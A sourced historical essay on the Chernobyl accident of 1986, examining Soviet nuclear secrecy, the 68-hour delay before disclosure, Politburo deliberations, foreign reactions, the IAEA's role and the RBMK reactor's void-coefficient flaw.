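# Chernobyl, Soviet nuclear openness and the rules on notifying other states of an accident

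## Soviet nuclear secrecy and accident reporting before April 1986

The Chernobyl disaster was an explosion and fire on 26 April 1986 at a nuclear power station in northern Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union. It was the worst nuclear power accident up to that time, and the wind carried its fallout over much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing in public for almost three days. Within five months, states had adopted two treaties, one on warning each other of such accidents and one on helping each other afterwards, and Soviet experts had explained the accident to foreign colleagues in Vienna. Some accounts also credit the disaster with larger changes in what Soviet citizens could read and what Moscow let foreign inspectors see. Judging such claims requires knowing how closed the Soviet nuclear industry was before the explosion and how little duty states then had to warn each other.

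The accident began during a test of whether the fourth reactor's turbine, as it ran down, could power the plant until the emergency diesel generators started. Engineers were about to shut down the reactor for repairs. On 3 July the Politburo, the committee of Communist Party leaders that took the main decisions in the Soviet Union, heard what had gone wrong. According to the working notes of the CPSU Politburo (1986), the reactor's power fell almost to nothing, and the operators brought it back to only 200 megawatts, although the test programme required at least 700. They had also withdrawn most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and hold the reaction in check. At 1:23:04 a.m. they closed the steam valves to the turbine. The order to stop the reactor came 36 seconds later, and within a few more seconds a surge of power blew the reactor and its building apart. The fire burned for at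 least a week. Malone, in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1987), a study in international law that relies on press reports for the events, traces the fallout over Scandinavia by 28 April, into central Europe by 5 May and, in small amounts, across the Pacific to the United States by 6 May. Twenty-eight people had died by the end of July.

### Who held the information

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type in which graphite slows the neutrons and water carries off the heat. It descended from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the secret ministry that made Soviet nuclear weapons, was still responsible for its design. The Ministry of Energy and Electrification, a civilian ministry, ran the power station. The operators therefore worked outside the weapons complex that employed the people who understood the reactor best.

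The split also let each side blame the other. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party's general secretary, asked Alexander Meshkov, the first deputy minister of Medium Machine Building, who was responsible for the 104 emergency shutdowns at Chernobyl over the previous five years. Meshkov answered that the station belonged to the Ministry of Energy. Gorbachev replied that Meshkov's ministry had escaped scientific, state and party control for thirty years. Yefim Slavsky, the minister, thought this a shocking thing to say about loyal communists. Gorbachev may have exaggerated, since it was convenient for the leadership to blame a ministry it should have controlled. But the safety inspectorate did little to check the ministry. The government had created it only three years earlier from a unit of the same ministry, and it covered only the nuclear parts of a station, while other inspectorates dealt with the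 pressure vessels and generators.

Outside the ministries, the censors of Glavlit, a state office, cleared newspapers, books and broadcasts before publication, and the KGB, the security police, reported to the party leadership on trouble at the plants. Drawing on declassified Ukrainian archives, Geist (2014) argues in *Political Fallout* that in April 1986 the party and the KGB feared the accident's threat to their legitimacy more than its threat to public health. The civil defence organisation, by contrast, pressed for prompt warnings. This finding concerns the days after the explosion, but the habits it describes were plainly older. A local official who learned of a nuclear accident could report it to his superiors, but he had no authority to tell the public and often no means of telling his counterpart at another plant.

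### The Leningrad accident of 1975

The clearest example of how secrecy harmed safety is a 1975 accident at the Leningrad nuclear power station. On 30 November, a fuel channel ruptured in the station's first reactor, an RBMK like those at Chernobyl, while the operators were bringing it back up to power. The accident damaged part of the core and released radioactive material, and the authorities published nothing about it.

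Viktor Bryukhanov, director at Chernobyl since 1970, told the Politburo in July 1986 that his station had faced essentially the same situation in 1982, when a channel in its first reactor failed and threw fuel into the graphite. He said "we did not know" that something similar had happened at Leningrad in 1975. Perhaps worse, he admitted that he had not known why the rules required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. During the April 1986 test, the reserve had fallen to between six and eight. The reason for the limit mattered a great deal because a design flaw meant that the rods could briefly speed up the reaction as they went in. An operator who took the limit for routine caution might well go below it to finish a test.

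Other speakers at the same meeting supported Bryukhanov's plea of ignorance, though he had an obvious motive to make it and a Soviet court convicted him the following year. Valery Legasov, a leading scientist at the Kurchatov Institute, which advised on the reactor, said that specialists had known about the reactor's weakness for 15 years. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister who led the government's inquiry, conceded that ministries had discussed each accident separately and that nobody had combined the lessons. The country had no training centre for RBMK staff, although in 1980 the government had ordered the ministries to set one up.

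The evidence suggests that secrecy explains well why the Leningrad lesson did not reach Chernobyl, but much less well why Chernobyl's managers did not learn from their own mishaps. The 1982 accident happened at Bryukhanov's own station, and the Ministry of Energy's investigators failed to find its cause. The ministry's governing board had not discussed the safety of nuclear stations since 1983. Geist cites a ministry report from that year that counted the cost of shutdowns at Ukrainian plants only in lost output and repairs, and did not estimate the danger. Shcherbina's commission ranked the operators' mistakes first among the causes of the 1986 accident and the design faults second. Shcherbina thought the managers had also failed to learn because the industry's advertised safety record had influenced everybody.

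### What the press could print

Soviet media constantly promoted the safety of nuclear power. *Chernobyl and Nuclear Power in the USSR* (Marples, 1986) quotes a Radio Moscow programme of April 1985 whose presenter assured a British listener that no Soviet nuclear station had ever had a major accident harmful to health. In February 1986 Radio Kiev described the Chernobyl plant as foolproof. As a rule, Soviet authorities kept silent about both large and small accidents, from the explosion of a nuclear waste tank in the Urals in 1957 to the breakdown of a steam generator at the Rovno plant in 1981, and did not reply to Western reports of them.

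The Soviet authorities disclosed slightly more about accidents in other industries than about those at nuclear plants. When methane exploded in a Ukrainian coal mine on 10 August 1979, the state news agency TASS announced it the next day in a few lines that acknowledged casualties without giving a number and promised aid to the families. Marples observes that the authorities could treat a mining disaster as an internal matter.

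Gorbachev, in office since March 1985, had promised glasnost (roughly "openness" or "publicity"), by which he meant wider public information and criticism. He used the word often in his address to the 27th Party Congress in February 1986, where he presented glasnost as an essential part of socialist democracy. At that stage, the party permitted and encouraged journalists to expose waste, idleness and incompetent officials because doing so might help the economy. Censorship and the list of forbidden subjects remained, and citizens gained no right to information.

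The Soviet press could still print a good deal within those limits, as Nahaylo (1986) showed in *Leaking the Nuclear News* two weeks after the explosion. In 1979 the party journal *Kommunist* carried a warning from Nikolai Dollezhal, the chief designer of the RBMK, and the economist Yuri Koryakin that new nuclear stations should be built well away from densely populated areas. In 1982 the trade union paper *Trud* printed letters from worried readers, including one from a construction foreman at the Smolensk station, who asked whether the experts might say a little more about what went on inside. On 27 March 1986, a month before the accident, *Literaturna Ukraina*, a weekly for Ukrainian intellectuals, published an attack by Lyubov Kovalevska on the construction of Chernobyl's fifth reactor. She described defective materials, disorganised work and demoralised builders.

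Kovalevska's article described late deliveries and bad workmanship, subjects on which the party wanted criticism. Nahaylo may have read too much into it when he took it as evidence that old construction faults had spread to the fourth reactor, where the accident happened. Shcherbina's commission later blamed the conduct of the test and the design of the reactor, neither of which she had discussed. Publication also did not oblige anyone to act. Leaders of both ministries had dismissed Dollezhal's warning as unsubstantiated, a Politburo member recalled in July 1986, and the stations were built where planned.

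Soviet openness did not extend to disasters at home. In January 1986 *Sovetskaya Rossiya* printed a letter from a reader who asked why Soviet television reported so well on earthquakes in Latin America and so badly on domestic tragedies. He thought silence did more ideological damage than bad news would. Printing such a complaint was new, or fairly new, but it had no visible effect on how officials reported accidents before April.

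After an incident involving other countries in 1983, the Soviet government admitted about as much as foreign evidence forced it to. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed over the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people aboard. Moscow first said that the intruding aircraft had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. But Japan and the United States had recordings of the fighter pilot's radio traffic, and on 6 September the Soviet government admitted that its forces had stopped the flight. Soviet searchers later recovered the airliner's flight recorders from the sea bed, but the recovery stayed secret until 1992.

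### What states owed one another

No general treaty required a state to tell others about a nuclear accident. Ships and aircraft had long had binding international safety rules, but three lawyers from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, write that governments thought of a power station's safety as a national affair because the station does not move. Their explanation appears in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1963 on helping each other after radiation accidents, and some neighbouring European states had made bilateral agreements. An attempt in the mid-1960s to draft a worldwide agreement on emergency assistance failed.

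Interest in an international agreement revived after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that government representatives prepare a convention on nuclear safety and mutual assistance. Of 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire in 1982, 44 indicated that they might be unable to cope with a major radiation accident alone. In a resolution adopted in February 1982, however, the IAEA's Board of Governors asked only for a group of experts to study the matter. Members saw the benefit of a binding agreement, but they expected the negotiation to take a long time and preferred to begin with advice that might later serve as the basis of a treaty.

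The first result was the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident*, issued in January 1984 as document INFCIRC/310. These are model terms that two governments could copy into an agreement or accept at short notice in an emergency. The state that asks for help directs the work on its own territory, pays the costs unless the two agree otherwise, and shields its helpers from legal claims. The helpers should consult that state before releasing anything to the public about their assistance. Adopting the terms does not oblige a state to request, accept, offer or provide assistance.

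A year later came the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), INFCIRC/321, which dealt with warning. The experts who wrote it advised that an event should count as reportable if it caused, or might cause, a release of radioactive material that could cross an international boundary and matter for radiological safety. They listed what the neighbouring state would need to know:

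- which facility was involved, what had happened and when, and how the accident might develop;
- the characteristics of the release, and the weather and water conditions that would spread it;
- the protective measures taken or recommended outside the plant, and the results of monitoring.

Each state should keep a contact point open day and night and test the lines often. The receiving government was to keep the information confidential, but the authorities on both sides of the border should, as far as possible, inform their publics at the same time.

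Soviet experts or observers attended the May 1984 meeting that produced the guidelines, so Moscow almost certainly knew what other governments would want to be told. But it had not committed to telling them. The guidelines say that neighbouring states "may wish to consider" making arrangements of this kind, and without such an arrangement the guidelines had no force. For practical purposes, they also applied only where the emergency planning zone around a plant, the area where the authorities prepare to shelter or evacuate people, crossed a border. Sweden is roughly a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl and had no land border with the Soviet Union, so even if Moscow had made agreements with all its neighbours, they might not have required it to notify Sweden.

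That left customary international law, which binds states through general practice rather than by treaty. It included a duty not to harm neighbouring states, which Malone traces to the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. Fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged forests in Washington state, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. In 1972 states at the Stockholm conference on the environment declared a similar responsibility in general terms. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, drew up rules on cross-border pollution in 1982 and maintained that they only restated existing law.

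The Corfu Channel case was the better precedent for a duty to warn. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and in 1949 the International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known of the minefield, whoever laid it, and should have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching vessels. The Court based this duty partly on considerations of humanity and partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. A government that knows a radioactive cloud is leaving its territory seems to be in much the same position, so the argument that the Soviet Union had a legal duty to warn is a respectable one. But it was an argument by analogy, and customary law did not settle how soon the warning had to come, what it had to contain, or how much radiation was enough to require one. Malone considered the Soviet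 Union "certainly responsible" for the damage abroad but thought enforcement virtually impossible. The International Court could hear a complaint only with the consent of both states, and the Soviet Union had never given general consent to its jurisdiction.

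## How the accident came to be disclosed, 26 April to 14 May 1986

The Soviet Union did not warn other countries while news of the accident passed up its hierarchy in stages. The times below are Moscow time, two hours ahead of Sweden's.

| Moscow time | Event | Hours since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April, 1:23 | The fourth reactor explodes | 0 |
| 26 April, before 4:30 | Officials in Moscow hear of the accident | under 3 |
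| 26 April, 20:00 | The Ukrainian government secretly orders preparations to evacuate Pripyat, the plant workers' town | about 19 |
| 27 April, about 7:00 | The government commission at the site tells Moscow how serious the accident is | about 30 |
| 27 April, 14:00 | The evacuation of Pripyat begins | about 36½ |
| 28 April, about 9:00 | Radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden | about 56 |
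| 28 April, 21:00 | First Soviet announcement | about 68 |
| 29 April | Moscow informs foreign governments and the IAEA | over 70 |

Accounts of the Forsmark alarm usually put it at about seven in the morning by Swedish clocks, so the Soviet announcement followed it by roughly 12 hours. (The figure of 14 hours comes from ignoring the time difference.)

### The first reports

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Experiments at Chernobyl* reports that Moscow was notified less than three hours after the explosion, according to Viktor Sidorenko, deputy chairman of the nuclear safety inspectorate. Dworaczek (2020), in *Władze Związku Sowieckiego wobec katastrofy czarnobylskiej*, a Polish study based on Soviet party documents, recounts that the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, heard at six that Saturday morning and telephoned Gorbachev. Gorbachev called a special meeting of the Politburo for Monday.

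What the two men had heard gave them little reason to hurry. In the first official report to the leadership, translated in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the Ministry of Energy said that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m. and that staff were cooling the reactor core. The Ministry of Health saw no need for special measures such as evacuating the town. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary in charge of energy, passed on an assurance from Bryukhanov, the plant's director, that the reactor was undamaged. In fact the explosion had destroyed the core, and firemen did not put out the fires around it until nearly 7 a.m.

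Part of the error came from the instruments. Geist explains in the notes to *Political Fallout* that the plant's working meters could register no more than 1,000 microroentgens an hour. The KGB therefore reported radiation of "up to 1000 microroentgen an hour" at the site, when the true level was some ten thousand times higher. It reported a maximum of 14 microroentgens an hour in Pripyat on Saturday morning, although levels in parts of the town were hundreds of times higher.

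Other errors look less innocent. The CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident: Social and Political Implications* (1987), a research paper declassified in 2025, reports testimony from the 1987 trial of the plant's managers. Witnesses said that plant officials had ordered staff to keep quiet about radiation levels, and that the officials' superiors received lower figures than the plant had measured. This testimony calls for some caution, because a Soviet court had good reason to blame local people. But it agrees with Higginbotham's account, in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, of an accident report that Bryukhanov signed sometime after ten on Saturday morning. The report listed one person dead and one missing, and greatly understated the radiation around the station.

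People sent by Moscow corrected the earlier account. Members of the government commission under Shcherbina arrived during Saturday and flew over the reactor in a helicopter. General Vladimir Pikalov, who commanded the army's chemical troops, drove to the station and measured the radiation himself. At about seven on Sunday morning the commission reported the bad news to Moscow, and Shcherbina decided, on the advice of civil defence officers, to evacuate Pripyat that afternoon. On Saturday evening the Ukrainian government had ordered some 1,100 buses to stand ready. Geist notes that many accounts wrongly date the evacuation decision to that evening.

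The roughly 45,000 people of Pripyat knew none of this. Schools and shops stayed open on Saturday. Health officers monitored radiation at the town's hospital as the first casualties came in, but residents later told Soviet film-makers that the same officers had denied there had been an accident. Residents had less than an hour's warning of the evacuation, and officials withheld any further explanation for fear of causing a panic. Buses cleared the town in under three hours.

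Early on Sunday afternoon the Central Committee received another report, from Yuri Izrael, the head of the state committee for weather and the environment. He had measurements from Saturday and Sunday, and wrote that the wind was carrying radioactive isotopes in every direction. He predicted that other countries would detect them. The leadership had therefore been told, some 30 hours before the announcement, that the accident was serious and that foreigners would probably find out.

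### The Politburo meeting of 28 April

The Politburo met on Monday, as Gorbachev had arranged. In 2000 a historian published nearly verbatim excerpts from the working record of the CPSU Politburo (1986). Dolgikh reported 1,000 roentgens near the reactor and 230 milliroentgens in the town. About 130 people with radiation poisoning were being treated in Moscow. The reactor was lost and would have to be buried. Helicopter crews had dropped 60 sacks of sand and other material into the crater, but 1,800 were needed. Gorbachev asked whether any measures had been planned for such a case, and Dolgikh replied that specialists would first have to analyse the causes and then devise some. Viktor Chebrikov, head of the KGB, said the population was calm, but that only a small circle of people knew about the accident.

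Gorbachev then asked what they were going to do with the information. Dolgikh said they must finish containing the source of the radiation, which did not answer the question. Gorbachev said they should issue a statement and "must not delay". Vitaly Vorotnikov, Yegor Ligachev, Alexander Yakovlev, Heydar Aliev and Chebrikov all agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the head of state, wanted wording that would not cause excessive anxiety or panic. He also suggested giving special information to "our friends", the allied governments that had bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should be told first.

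The statement followed Gromyko's advice more than Gorbachev's. It reported in a few short sentences that an accident had damaged one reactor at the Chernobyl station, that the authorities were dealing with the consequences and helping those affected, and that the government had set up a commission. The Politburo left out the death, the evacuated town and the dangerous radiation it had just heard about, and gave no advice on precautions. The main television news that evening carried the statement as its twenty-first item. Dworaczek found that one Ukrainian newspaper printed it the next day between football results and a report on a chess tournament. *Izvestia* in Moscow did not print it until 30 April.

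It is less clear whether those at the meeting knew that Sweden had detected the radiation. The published record doesn't give the time of the meeting, but Dolgikh quoted radiation readings taken at nine that morning, so it cannot have begun before the time of the Forsmark alarm. Nobody in the excerpts mentions Sweden or any other foreign measurement. Ryzhkov said only that the cloud had reached the upper atmosphere over Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before. Dobrynin spoke as if the Americans had yet to discover the accident, which would be odd if he knew that Swedish scientists were already tracing the cloud. Most likely, members expected foreigners to detect the accident but had not yet heard that any had, though a fuller record might show otherwise.

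If so, fear of discovery may well have forced the Politburo's decision, and the Swedes did not force it in the simple way that many accounts suggest. Izrael's forecast had made it clear that this accident, unlike earlier ones, would not remain a domestic matter.

### Sweden's part

The fallout reached Sweden, some 900 miles away, in about a day, according to Savranskaya (2020) in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, a second volume of documents from the same archive. Within two days of the accident, Swedish experts had worked out almost everything that had happened. On 28 April Swedish officials asked Moscow whether any Soviet nuclear station had leaked. Moscow said no, then announced the accident within hours, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Cite Local Officials' Misjudgment*. The denial may have been a lie, but given Chebrikov's remark about the small circle, the officials who issued it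 may not have known about the accident.

A heavily redacted memo to the CIA's director shows that the agency learned of the accident only on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement. American officials first saw the wrecked building on 29 April, in satellite photographs. Dobrynin was therefore right that the Americans would notice the accident, but without the Swedish monitors and the Soviet announcement they would have noticed it later than he seems to have assumed.

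Three sources where one would expect to find a Swedish threat to report the matter to the IAEA do not mention one, although popular accounts often say that such a threat broke the Soviet silence. The CIA paper describes "angry demands for information from Sweden" before the announcement, Dworaczek describes fruitless Swedish enquiries, and the Los Angeles Times describes a question and a denial. The IAEA also had no power to compel an answer. A Swedish diplomat may have said something of the kind, but the Politburo had enough reason to disclose the accident without it.

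### Why it took 68 hours

Three explanations are in circulation for the delay, and they cover different parts of it.

False reports from the plant explain most of Saturday's delay. Dworaczek thinks they were the main reason for the lack of quick and decisive action, and argues that the usual Polish view, that the Russians simply wanted to hide everything, is only part of the truth. Until about seven on Sunday morning the leadership could reasonably believe that there was a fire at the power station but the reactor was intact, although the army had begun to send more worrying reports during Saturday. That leaves the 38 hours before the announcement to explain. By Sunday afternoon Moscow knew enough to evacuate a town, and therefore enough to announce an accident. CIA analysts drew a similar conclusion from how quickly generals and ministers had reached the site. Soviet officials later complained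 of poor internal communications, but the leadership seems to have had the channels it needed.

The lack of a radiological warning system made matters worse. The plant could not measure radiation beyond its own site, and nobody surveyed Pripyat thoroughly until the chemical troops did so on Saturday evening. On 29 April the Politburo set up an Operational Group under Ryzhkov to run the response. At its first meeting the group still could not get a precise account of how much contamination there was or where, so it sent Izrael to Chernobyl to find out. Izrael's committee had instruments, and its forecast on Sunday was good, but the country had no procedure for warning the public as soon as a high reading came in. This helps to explain why Soviet statements were vague and health advice came late. It does not explain the silence, because a government can announce an accident before it has mapped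 the fallout, and the announcement of 28 April contained no measurements.

That leaves deliberate concealment, for which the evidence is strongest after the announcement, when ignorance was no longer an excuse:

- The KGB confiscated radiation monitors from institutes and laboratories in Kiev, reportedly to control information and keep the city calm, and returned them about two weeks later.
- Administrators at Kiev's Institute of Cybernetics stopped colleagues from posting radiation levels, on the ground that these were secret.
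- The May Day parades went ahead, with children taking part, although the leadership knew that radiation exceeded the permitted levels.
- The Ukrainian health minister gave the republic its first public health warnings on 5 May, nine days after the explosion.
- On 8 May the party sent its propagandists a circular with the message that the authorities were informing the population promptly and fully. As Geist notes, it also instructed them to destroy it after reading.

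Officials who defended the secrecy usually said they wanted to avoid panic. Ivan Yemelyanov, a deputy director of the institute that had designed the reactor, told the Italian communist newspaper *L'Unità* in late May that "we could not cause terror in Kiev". He probably meant it, and in a city of 2.5 million people the fear had some basis. But the secrecy did not keep people calm for long. Kiev residents noticed that the families of party members had suddenly left for "vacation" on 28 April. By 30 April police informants in Ukrainian cities were reporting talk of up to 600 deaths. Dworaczek also suspects that the nuclear industry wanted to protect its reputation for safety, which is plausible, but he offers no document that shows it.

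Roughly, the Soviet leadership was silent for the first 30 hours because it had been misinformed, and for much of the time after that because it was concealing the accident. Its reluctance to interrupt the weekend also played some part. Misinformation and concealment can't be fully separated, because the managers who misled Moscow on Saturday had learned to hide bad news in the same system.

### Whether Gorbachev was overruled

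Soon after the accident, a story spread that Gorbachev had wanted to announce it at once but his colleagues had stopped him. The CIA paper contains a report, its source redacted, that every Politburo member except Chebrikov and Vorotnikov had resisted him early in the crisis. Dobrynin gave West European communists the same impression. The CIA's analysts did not fully trust the story. They thought Gorbachev's supporters might have spread it to clear him, and they had heard a conflicting story in which Vladimir Shcherbitsky, the Ukrainian party leader, contacted Gorbachev within an hour of the accident to ask for instructions and Gorbachev told him to say nothing. Supposedly, the instruction came in a cable, which Shcherbitsky kept as protection in case Gorbachev tried to retire him.

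Neither story fits well with what has since come out. In the record of 28 April, Gorbachev does call for a quick statement, as his supporters said, but nobody argues against him. Ligachev and Aliev, who might have been expected to resist, both speak in favour of publishing. The resistance might have come earlier, on the Saturday or Sunday, but Gorbachev had chosen the date of the meeting himself and could have brought it forward. For the story about the cable to hold, Shcherbitsky would have had to reach Gorbachev by about half past two in the morning, but in Dworaczek's account the first call to Gorbachev came from Ryzhkov after six.

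Gorbachev seems to have favoured prompt disclosure on Monday, but there is no good evidence that he pushed for it on Sunday, when a warning would have done more to help people in the path of the fallout. He also approved, or at least accepted, a statement that gave almost no information, and then did not speak publicly about the accident for another 16 days.

### What other governments were told

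The Politburo met again on 29 April and agreed on a fuller statement for Soviet citizens. It acknowledged two deaths, the evacuation and some release of radioactive material, and said that the radiation had stabilised. A separate message told foreign governments that contamination was spreading in several directions and exceeded permitted levels, although not by enough to require special protective measures. Gorbachev had wanted to inform the Soviet public first, and he did, but they were not told about the spread or the excess levels.

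Moscow's message still gave little detail. Contrary to the IAEA's guidelines of the previous year, it did not specify which substances had escaped or in what quantities, though Soviet specialists had at least a rough idea. Zbigniew Szałajda, deputy prime minister of Poland, an ally, reached Ryzhkov by telephone on the evening of 28 April. Ryzhkov admitted that there had been an accident at a nuclear station but could not or would not say more. The IAEA heard on 29 April, according to its spokesman, but Andronik Petrosyants, who headed the Soviet committee on atomic energy, insisted that he had notified the agency immediately after he learned of the accident. Both statements can be true only if Petrosyants did not learn of the accident until three days after it happened.

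American diplomats in Moscow had to rely mostly on Western radio for information. In cables of 29 April, kept in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986), a folder of White House files, they reported that neither they nor other Western embassies had found a Soviet official willing to discuss the accident. The Swedish ambassador had submitted a long list of technical questions and received no answers. The foreign ministry had closed Kiev to diplomats and journalists until at least 4 May, but Intourist, the state travel agency, was still taking tourists there. The BBC reported that Soviet representatives had asked nuclear officials in Stockholm for advice on putting out a fire at a nuclear power station. The Swedes replied that they had no reactors of that type and suggested asking Britain. Moscow made a similar request in Bonn. A State Department briefing in the Reagan Library shows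 that Moscow declined American help with thanks and gave Washington no technical information beyond its public announcements.

Rumours filled this gap. The news agency UPI, relying on a single contact in Kiev, reported more than 2,000 deaths. American intelligence considered the Soviet figure of two "preposterous". George Shultz, the secretary of state, told reporters he would bet them $10 that it was very low, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), although a member of the US government's own task force thought it might be right. The figure was correct for the first day, but the Soviet government had concealed so much else that people did not believe it.

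### Criticism abroad

Governments across Europe ordered health precautions and protested to Moscow, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported. On 12 May the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from the Soviet Union and most of Eastern Europe until the end of the month. The suspension was a health measure, but it also cost the Soviet Union's allies money while Moscow was insisting that the fallout threatened nobody abroad.

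The leaders of seven large industrial countries, including the United States, Japan and West Germany, were due to meet in Tokyo in early May. Washington wanted them to concentrate on terrorism. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Nations Vow to Raise Nuclear Issue in Tokyo* (1986) reported that Japan, West Germany and Italy insisted on discussing nuclear safety as well, while US Secretary of State George Shultz did not want the accident to dominate the talks. In their statement, the leaders expressed sympathy, offered aid and asked the Soviet Union for information on the cause so that other countries with nuclear power could avoid a similar accident. They also called for wider IAEA guidelines on sharing information. The pressure for general rules therefore came partly from governments that had their own reactors to defend.

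In private the Americans were more calculating. On 3 May the State Department sent Shultz a strategy paper, excerpted in The Crises Research Project's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident*, a student collection of documents. The paper argued that the accident had weakened the Soviet Union at home and abroad and that the United States could benefit. But it advised caution, because European anger would cool and Washington might then look self-righteous. Public alarm about nuclear technology could also hurt the United States, perhaps more than the Soviet Union, because a democratic government would have to respond to it. The paper therefore recommended offering aid, working through the IAEA and showing by example how a government ought to disclose an accident, then letting "the record speak for itself" so that Europeans could reach their own conclusions.

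Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, called the Soviet response a "PR fiasco" and warned that it would make the Soviet leaders testy. He feared that if Washington exploited the accident too openly, European opinion might turn against Washington and Gorbachev might feel cornered in the arms negotiations. But he wrote that there were still "ways we can capitalize on this indirectly".

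### The Soviet reply

Moscow responded to the criticism by releasing more information and campaigning against its critics. The details came out unevenly at first. Boris Yeltsin, then the party chief in Moscow, told reporters during a visit to West Germany that readings close to the reactor had been as high as 200 roentgens an hour and that 49,000 people had been evacuated. Georgi Arbatov, a well-known Soviet expert on America, came close to an apology on a phone-in programme when he said that "information should have been given and was given", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). He added that there had perhaps been technical delays. On 5 May the party secretariat told officials to brief the ambassadors of socialist countries systematically, and those of capitalist and Third World countries only from time to time.

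The first press conference, on 6 May, came ten days after the explosion and drew about 500 journalists. Two officials read prepared statements for half of the 70 minutes, and the moderator allowed ten questions, six of them submitted in writing, before he closed the session to groans. Shcherbina disclosed that the evacuation had begun only 36 hours after the explosion, and blamed the delay on local experts who had misjudged the accident. The officials called the announcement of 28 April "timely" without explaining why it had taken so long. When Western journalists later asked Sidorenko why, he replied that the competent government bodies had given the information and "that is all".

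By then the Soviet press had devoted more space to attacking Western governments for stirring up a "hullabaloo" than to describing the accident. Commentators alleged that reactor failures were more common and more serious in the West. The magazine *Ogonyok* printed a caricature of the West captioned "Irradiation by Lies". The exaggerated death tolls gave the campaign real errors to point to, and the CIA paper concedes that it had some success in turning public anger towards the West. The campaign was less successful in the regions exposed to fallout. Residents of Kiev were particularly angry to learn that Poland had given children iodine, which keeps the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine, while their own government had told them nothing.

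### Blix's visit and Gorbachev's address

Hans Blix, the Swedish director general of the IAEA, had asked to visit. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, recommended inviting him, writing to the Central Committee that Blix was "objective" and that his visit would make it easier to turn away other countries that wanted to send specialists. The Operational Group approved a detailed programme for the visit. Blix arrived on 5 May with two colleagues, including the head of the agency's nuclear safety division. He obtained permission to go to the disaster area, but only for a short helicopter flight.

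On 9 May Blix gave a press conference in Moscow, where he and his colleagues said that life in the contaminated areas was normal and that radiation was fairly low. Dworaczek regards this as a propaganda success for the Kremlin, and suggests that Blix could hardly have behaved otherwise, since the IAEA existed partly to promote nuclear power. Another historian, Natalia Baranovska, has pointed to the large Soviet contribution to the agency's budget. These suspicions about motive are reasonable, and the reassurance was certainly premature.

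But Blix also secured two commitments that no government had managed to get: the Soviet Union would supply radiation readings from seven monitoring stations, one of them less than 70 kilometres from Chernobyl, and would prepare a detailed report on the causes, course and consequences of the accident and present it to the IAEA's member states. Shevardnadze had recommended the invitation partly to keep foreign experts out, but it led to a Soviet promise to explain the accident to them.

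Gorbachev finally spoke on television on 14 May. He gave figures for the dead and those in hospital, expressed sympathy for the victims and thanked the foreign doctors and specialists who had helped. He called for an international conference under the IAEA and a larger role for the agency. He also accused Western governments and media of exploiting the accident, and announced that the Soviet Union would extend its moratorium on nuclear tests. Gorbachev later said he had waited until he knew enough to speak. CIA analysts thought he had wanted others to take the blame first, so that the public would associate him with the recovery. Both could be true. Dworaczek adds that, by mid-May, Gorbachev may have come to think that frankness would help his image at home and in the West.

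In its reply, preserved in the Reagan Library, the United States welcomed the proposals on nuclear safety and backed prompt reporting of accidents, but rejected the accusations. It denied that it or its partners at Tokyo had tried to use the tragedy for political gain. That denial is hard to reconcile with the strategy paper Shultz had received eleven days earlier. The reply also described any inaccurate press reports as "an inevitable result of the extreme secrecy" with which Soviet authorities had handled the accident.

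## What Soviet experts told the world, and what they withheld

After Moscow promised the IAEA's member states a full account, Soviet leaders had to decide how much of their findings to share. At the Politburo session of 3 July 1986, less than eight weeks before the IAEA meeting in Vienna, Shcherbina blamed the operators but also called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous" and said that flaws in their design had turned a series of mistakes into an explosion. Two of those flaws matter most for judging what the Soviet experts said in Vienna.

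### The void coefficient and the control rods

*The Chernobyl Accident: Updating of INSAG-1* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, explained the physics of the accident. It was the second report on Chernobyl by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA's director general. Steam bubbles in boiling water are called voids, and the void coefficient measures how much the chain reaction speeds up or slows down as they multiply. The reaction needs slow neutrons. In most Western power reactors the cooling water slows them, so more steam weakens the reaction. In an RBMK the graphite slows the neutrons and the water mainly absorbs them. When the water boils away it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the power rises and boils away more water, which raises the power further.

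The size of the effect depends on the state of the core. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry account, notes that a new RBMK core has a negative void coefficient. As the fuel burned, the designers allowed plants to remove the fixed absorbers installed in a new core, and the coefficient became strongly positive. According to calculations made after the accident, losing all the water from such a core would have added four to five times the reactivity needed for the power to run away in fractions of a second. At high power, the heating of the fuel outweighed the effect of the steam, but below about a fifth of full power it did not, and the operators ran the test at about 6 per cent. Shcherbina told the Politburo that the coefficient had proved to be twice what the designers had projected.

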